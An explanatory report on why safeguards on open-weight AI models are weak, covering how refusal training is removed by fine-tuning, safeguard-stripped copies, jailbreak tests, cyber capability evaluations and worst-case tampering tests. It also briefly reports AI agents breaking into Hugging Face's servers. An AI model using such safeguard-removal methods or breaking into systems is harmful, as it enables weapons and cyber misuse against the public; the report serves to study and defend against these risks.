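# Safeguards for open-weight AI models and the case for stronger controls

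## What a developer can no longer control once weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and change, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that the developer or a host controls, and users reach them only through a service. Most of the measures that keep a commercial AI service from helping with a crime run on the company's servers, separately from the model, so someone who downloads a model does not get them. This has become a more pressing problem as open models have narrowed the gap with the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, estimates that open models are now 3 to 12 months behind.

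### Weights, training and refusals

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The model's abilities come from these numbers rather than from rules that someone wrote down.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. That training was expensive, but copying the finished model costs next to nothing. OpenAI stored most of the weights at little more than four bits each, so the model is a 60.8-gibibyte file that runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

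The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and gains broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune this base model by training it further on examples chosen for a purpose, such as answers written by people. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely.

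Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for illicit advice, only by changing its weights, just as other training changed them to teach it French or arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights can therefore fine-tune the model to reverse that change, with far less work than the original training took. Dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

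People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reserves "fully open" for releases that include the training data and the training process. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter a model but cannot repeat its training from scratch or see the data it was trained on. Openness ranges from models that a company keeps for internal use, through paid online access, to the release of everything. Making the weights downloadable matters far more for safeguards than any other step on that scale. Publishing the data and code as well helps outsiders study a model, but the developer has already given up control of its use by releasing the weights.

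### The layers around a closed model

Engineers distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A developer who publishes weights releases only the model, and much of the protection is in the rest of the system.

When someone asks a model on a hosted service for something dangerous, the request comes from an account whose owner's identity the company may have checked, a practice known as "know your customer". A filter examines the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because it has been trained to refuse such requests. Another filter examines the answer before the user sees it. Over weeks and months, the company also looks for patterns of abuse across accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can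 lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If a model is found to be faulty, the company can patch it or take it offline.

These layers don't stop every attack. The Singapore agenda cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use. But a company that runs the service can notice an attack, close the gap for every user at once and shut out the attacker.

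The only safeguards contained in downloaded weights are refusal training and the effects of whatever the developer kept out of the training data. These still affect the many people who run a model exactly as they received it, so for them the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos went too far when he told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to follow the company's safety policies by default, and a user who changes nothing will encounter refusals. But once the weights are public, refusal training has no protection of its own against someone who wants to remove it.

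A developer can publish filters with the weights, and some do, but the user decides whether to switch them on. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful because they guard against accidental harm and unsophisticated abusers, and save work for companies that build products on the model. OpenAI tells these companies that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection of its hosted services. It chose the title "model card" over its usual "system card", explaining that other people would build the systems.

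A developer cannot check accounts or monitor for misuse when someone runs the model privately. A business that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can do some of both, since it sees their accounts and requests. But the host decides whether to make these checks, and a customer who dislikes them can switch to another host or buy a graphics processor to run the model privately.

The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues point out that this can matter a great deal when many applications are built on a few base models, because one unrepaired flaw then appears in all of them. A developer can also stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

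### Modification, unobserved use and irreversible release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024), an early attempt to say what sets these models apart, lists five distinctive properties. Two of them are losses of control for the developer, who cannot take back access and cannot monitor or moderate use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that people can modify open weights arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, and much of the later work has adopted this description.

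Modifying a model can add abilities or remove them. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, while a criminal might fine-tune the same model on material its developer had deliberately left out of its training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and CBS News found over 8,000 entries under one common label for such copies on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The CBS figure is a count of search results, so it probably includes many near-duplicates, but it shows that modified copies are easy to find. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and a firm that adapts a model for customer service may not notice. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough data and fine-tuning, so the realistic aim is to make this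 difficult.

Because an open-weight model runs on the user's own hardware, the developer does not see the requests, cannot connect an incident to a person, and gets no warning when a new kind of abuse appears. Researchers also have trouble measuring how far a model has spread or what people do with it, which makes it hard to say whether publishing it did more good or harm. Privacy from the developer is also a reason organisations with confidential records want open weights.

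Two episodes at OpenAI, a few months apart, show what irreversibility means in practice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

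OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Pre-release testing failed to stop the problem, but OpenAI was able to correct it after release because it still controlled the model.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues put the larger model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, a figure that counts downloads rather than people. If a fault like GPT-4o's had been found in gpt-oss, OpenAI could not have fixed it for everyone by rewriting a standing instruction overnight or returning all users to an earlier version. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models and that it would be unable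 to add mitigations or revoke access. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely on testing before release to catch faults that could still be corrected after release in a closed model.

Reviewers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together increase risk substantially. A developer who notices the increase cannot withdraw the models already released.

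### Who can modify a model, and who benefits

How much any of this matters depends on who is able to use it. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They run models with existing software and rely on bypass tools that others have published.
- Skilled developers work with a single computing node and publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing.
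- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to retrain a whole model and to build elaborate agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model's developer.

A professional team needs to strip a model's safeguards only once. If the team puts its copy online, an ordinary user can download it and run it with no more skill than the original required. A developer therefore has to consider whether anyone who might share the result can defeat a safeguard, even if most users can't. Tse and colleagues infer that a developer may need to hold back an open model at a lower level of dangerous ability than a closed one, because a closed service can at least try to control who uses it.

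The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power to run, which limits who can misuse them. The same framework therefore predicts that misuse of frontier models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Hardware is a weaker barrier for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which needs only one graphics processor. Ordinary users could also use a larger model with its safeguards removed if someone else hosted it.

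An attacker also needs more than skill with models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field, money and available time. A trained biologist may be unable to retrain a model but can use a copy that someone else has retrained and republished. Such a copy is much less help to an engineer who can retrain a model but knows no biology.

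### Why developers publish weights all the same

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, and some safety research, such as work on a model's internal workings, is impossible without them. Firms and public bodies can keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of neglected languages can adapt models that weren't designed for them, and people outside a few companies can build on advanced AI. Open weights can also help defend against cyberattacks. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. People disagree about whether such benefits outweigh the risks for the most capable models.

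### Where control remains

Casper and colleagues give special attention to technical safeguards that work for open releases and that users cannot trivially disable. These criteria exclude output filters. The safeguards that qualify apply at four points in a model's life.

Before training, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the data, so the model contains less hazardous knowledge for anyone to recover. After training, the developer can try to make the model resist tampering, or at least make tampering slow and expensive. Releasing the weights is irreversible, so the developer can first test what a capable adversary could turn the model into, and then widen access in stages or withhold the weights. Once the weights are public, control passes from the developer to others. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope decide which copies they carry and on what terms, and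 researchers can try to work out which original a modified copy descends from.

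## How capable open models are and how they are misused

### The leading open-weight models

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. In the second half of 2026 these include GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and V4 Pro from DeepSeek. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and OpenAI those of its gpt-oss models, but both keep their most capable models closed.

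Developers use the Chinese models heavily. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models there, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably overstate the open models' share of all use.

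Open models can also do more kinds of work than they could a year ago. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. They judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one.

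### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the most recent closed model that an open model can match, then counting the months between the two releases. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times article in The Irish Times, gives an older rule of thumb of six to twelve months but doesn't explain how it was measured.

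Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best models. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

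The 5% rule favors open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it can count as matching newer models under the 5% rule than under the strict one.

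A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models are improving quickly. Over the same months the best open model trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also distinguishes the lag in time from the difference in ability, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

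The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because the people who run them may keep their questions secret by using an outside host that promises not to store data, and that host may run a degraded version of the open model.

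How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models depends on the benchmarks used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as closed models that were two months old, but on CAISI's own tests it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields, committed to the list in advance, and considered two of the benchmarks free of leaked questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language.

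CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists use to compare exam candidates. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results, then rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are more than ten times as high.

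CAISI used the same approach for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The lag therefore depends on the skill being measured as well as on the test.

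The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate that open models lagged the frontier by four to eight months overall. AISI followed with its own measurements for cybersecurity in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

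| Source and date | Open models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, including private tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cybersecurity | 6 months; 4 months |
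| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates of "six to twelve months" and "four months" come from different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence of a trend. Epoch's own estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed, but Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. All these estimates leave out closed models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

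Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best models within a year.

### Cyber ability in detail

AISI's July study used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen tasks need only a general technical background, 25 need roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

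In the second test, AISI had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in cyber ability.

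AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, but the security company Irregular found the same weakness. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 overall but rates it less reliable. In two suites of long tasks, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the tasks. Open models may therefore be further behind at completing a long attack than at carrying out its individual steps.

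Open models' low price may partly make up for their lower reliability, because an attacker who can afford many attempts has less need of a reliable model. At advertised prices, one full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the sharp jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

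Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in ten attempts at The Last Ones, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-protected company.

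The institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

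The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why a model with strong general scores might be weaker at offensive cyber work. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, which means training a model on Claude Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so those outputs would contain little of it. This explanation is speculative and holds only if the accusation is true.

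In August, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai did the testing with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and then published the weights.

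### How the models respond to dangerous requests

SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the evaluation showed that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. SaferAI ran its tests through Z.ai's service, so the results include the effect of any filters Z.ai applies on its servers.

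CAISI instead downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines without extra filters, as a private user would. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose, it never refused. Offensive and defensive security work often look alike, so a model that refuses only when the user states a malicious purpose will still help many attackers.

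GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The American models ran with their companies' filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any. These conditions match what people get when they use a hosted American model or run a Chinese one themselves, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training.

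Safeguards on other open models did little to hinder government testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but this barely slowed the testing, and Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack that AISI or CAISI set. None of these tests used copies with their safeguards removed, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse Kimi K3.

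### Copies without safeguards

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI-safety group Alice tested models with their safeguards removed. The newspaper used a free tool and no specialist hardware to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, and the model then answered questions that the original had refused. Altered models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, answered prompts about chemical and biological weapons, malware and the sexual abuse of children. The tests don't show whether the answers about weapons were accurate, or whether they would have helped someone more than a search engine would.

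The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and the second counts downloads rather than users. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called such removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models for safety before launch. Meta declined to comment.

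The supply of model copies without safeguards appears to be growing. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, searched Hugging Face for two labels that mark such copies and found about 7,000 models. In 2026, CBS News counted more than 8,000 under just one of those labels. The two searches are too different to give a rate of growth, but the narrower search returned more models, which implies that the number has risen.

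Many people who download these copies or use other lightly restricted models have no criminal purpose. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed-model companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models give these academics an alternative. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards used to take an informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for an average one.

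### Actual misuse and demonstrations

The best-documented misuse involves image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. The charity has found that offenders continue to choose open models to make such images because the models run offline on the offenders' own devices, which leaves few opportunities to moderate the content or detect the crime. Casper considers non-consensual sexual deepfakes, including those of children, one of the first areas in which AI is doing widespread and devastating harm.

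There is much less evidence that criminals are using open language models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. This shows that criminals are interested, and perhaps that some have tried the model, but it doesn't identify an attack or a victim.

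Most of the alarming results come from researchers. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce material about terrorism, assassinations, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mindgard used only prompts, without changing the weights. Its founder acknowledges that people now commonly jailbreak models of all kinds, but he was more concerned that the model went on producing such material without further prompting.

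Epoch's October 2026 report on GLM-5.3 comes closer to a practical attack. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed one click from the victim. The researchers did not report that any criminal had carried out such an attack.

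The small number of documented real-world cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. When someone runs a model on a private computer, no company sees the requests, so misuse is discovered only if a victim reports it, investigators examine the machine, or the users talk about it.

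## Estimating before release the worst a model could be made to do

Developers find out little about how people misuse a model once its weights are public, so they have to estimate the danger before release. Most test the version they plan to release, but an attacker can modify it. A worst-case evaluation measures what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. To run one, the developer has to make a copy of its own model more dangerous, as an adversary would, then test the copy and keep it private.

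### Why testing the released model gives only a lower bound

When a tester writes prompts and reads a model's answers, the worst answer found proves that the model can do at least that much harm. The tester cannot rule out worse behaviour, because nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Prompt testing also doesn't cover what someone who holds the weights could make the model do by changing them or by interfering with its internal activity while it runs.

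Che and colleagues borrow a principle from safety engineering, where a designer plans a building to carry several times its expected load. To see how much tampering adds to a test, they took a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge. This produced 64 versions that appeared to know less about hazardous biology, and they added one that other researchers had published. They tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on each version. They scored the results on biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

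The original model scored 70%. The version that best combined forgetting the biology with keeping its other abilities scored 26%, and the best prompt attack raised that only to 28%. Tampering brought the score back to 66%, so a tester who tried only prompt attacks would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests for closed models too, because the results give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract.

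All 65 models were derived from one small model, so larger models may behave differently. A tampering test brings the estimate closer to the true worst case but still gives only a lower bound, since a tester who has tried six kinds of tampering can't rule out a seventh that works better.

### How the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much of a model's danger its safeguards are holding back. The researchers, from the AI-safety organisation FAR.AI, estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two scores:

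effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is its score on the WMDP questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The safety gap is the difference between the model's result with safeguards removed and its result as released.

The team applied this to five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models, whatever their size, complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, but with their safeguards removed they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give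 effective capabilities of 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the original models stayed below 0.05.

The safety gap therefore widens as models grow. Testing only the released versions would show almost no change in danger with size, because larger models know more but also refuse more reliably. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied much more often than other models in its family, even with its safeguards in place.

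Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Another removal technique caused almost no damage.

The trend is more trustworthy than the individual values. A model with no relevant knowledge that answered 95% of the dangerous questions would still score about 0.24, because a quarter of random guesses are correct. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on WMDP, which would mean the measure overstates the danger. They studied only two families of models, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

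### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI attempted a more ambitious estimate before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker by applying its most effective training methods to the larger gpt-oss model.

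OpenAI first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It then trained copies of that version to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking, to see whether they would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

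The researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference point because the company had already judged it to be below High, though by then OpenAI was treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

Four of the biology tests were OpenAI's own versions of work that a would-be attacker might find difficult:

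| Test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Free response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
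| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in procedures that scientists had used but never put online | Worse | Clearly better |

The released model scored 0% on the free-response test because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this capability. The fine-tuned copy still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had given it extra training in that skill.

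SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

The hacking results were weaker. OpenAI used five simulated networks and a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. Training on 264 challenges may have slightly improved the model's performance on unseen professional-level ones, but the change was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. On the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless the testers gave them hints.

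Removing refusals could not help much on the hacking tests, since the original gpt-oss never refused them. The model mostly failed for more general reasons. It managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. None of the other techniques the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would help by fitting a curve to the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

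pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how closely the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means retries tend to fail for the same reasons, so each adds less. The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

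After reviewing the work, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and they say this contributed to the decision to publish.

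METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed for OpenAI the method used to test gpt-oss. METR (2025) did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, so its review supports the testing method more than the decision to release the model.

### Marginal risk as a calculation

OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases, because it could do so little once the weights were public. As a calculation, marginal risk is the difference between two levels of expected harm:

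marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Nobody can measure either term directly, so developers compare test scores. The relevant difference is between the new model at its worst and the best alternative that an attacker could already use:

added ability = max(0, W − B).

W is the new model's worst-case score and B is the score of the best available alternative. The result can't fall below zero, because publishing a weaker model does not take a stronger one away from anyone.

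Suppose that a new model scores 10 out of 100 on a test of hazardous biology as released, because it refuses most questions, and 62 after its developer has made it as dangerous as possible. The best existing open model scores 58, and the best closed model scores 66 with its safeguards off. These four invented numbers support very different claims:

| Comparison | Difference | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
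| Released model and best open model | 10 − 58 = −48 | The release looks harmless, but only because the model refuses |
| Worst case and released model | 62 − 10 = 52 | The safeguards hold back a lot of ability; this is the safety gap, not marginal risk |
| Worst case and best open model | 62 − 58 = 4 | The release adds a little |
| Worst case and best closed model | 62 − 66 = −4 | The release adds nothing, if attackers can fully use the closed model |

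The condition in the last row can change the result. If the closed model's filters and account checks limit an attacker to the equivalent of 30 points, the best alternative is the open model at 58, and the release adds 4 points. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the real service. That was reasonable for checking whether gpt-oss stayed below High, but it probably overstates what most attackers could get from o3.

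The open baseline may also be too low, because the 58 describes the rival model as its developer published it, whereas the 62 includes the benefit of adversarial training. If the same training would lift the rival to 61, the new model adds only 1 point. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the open models they compared with gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that the release added little.

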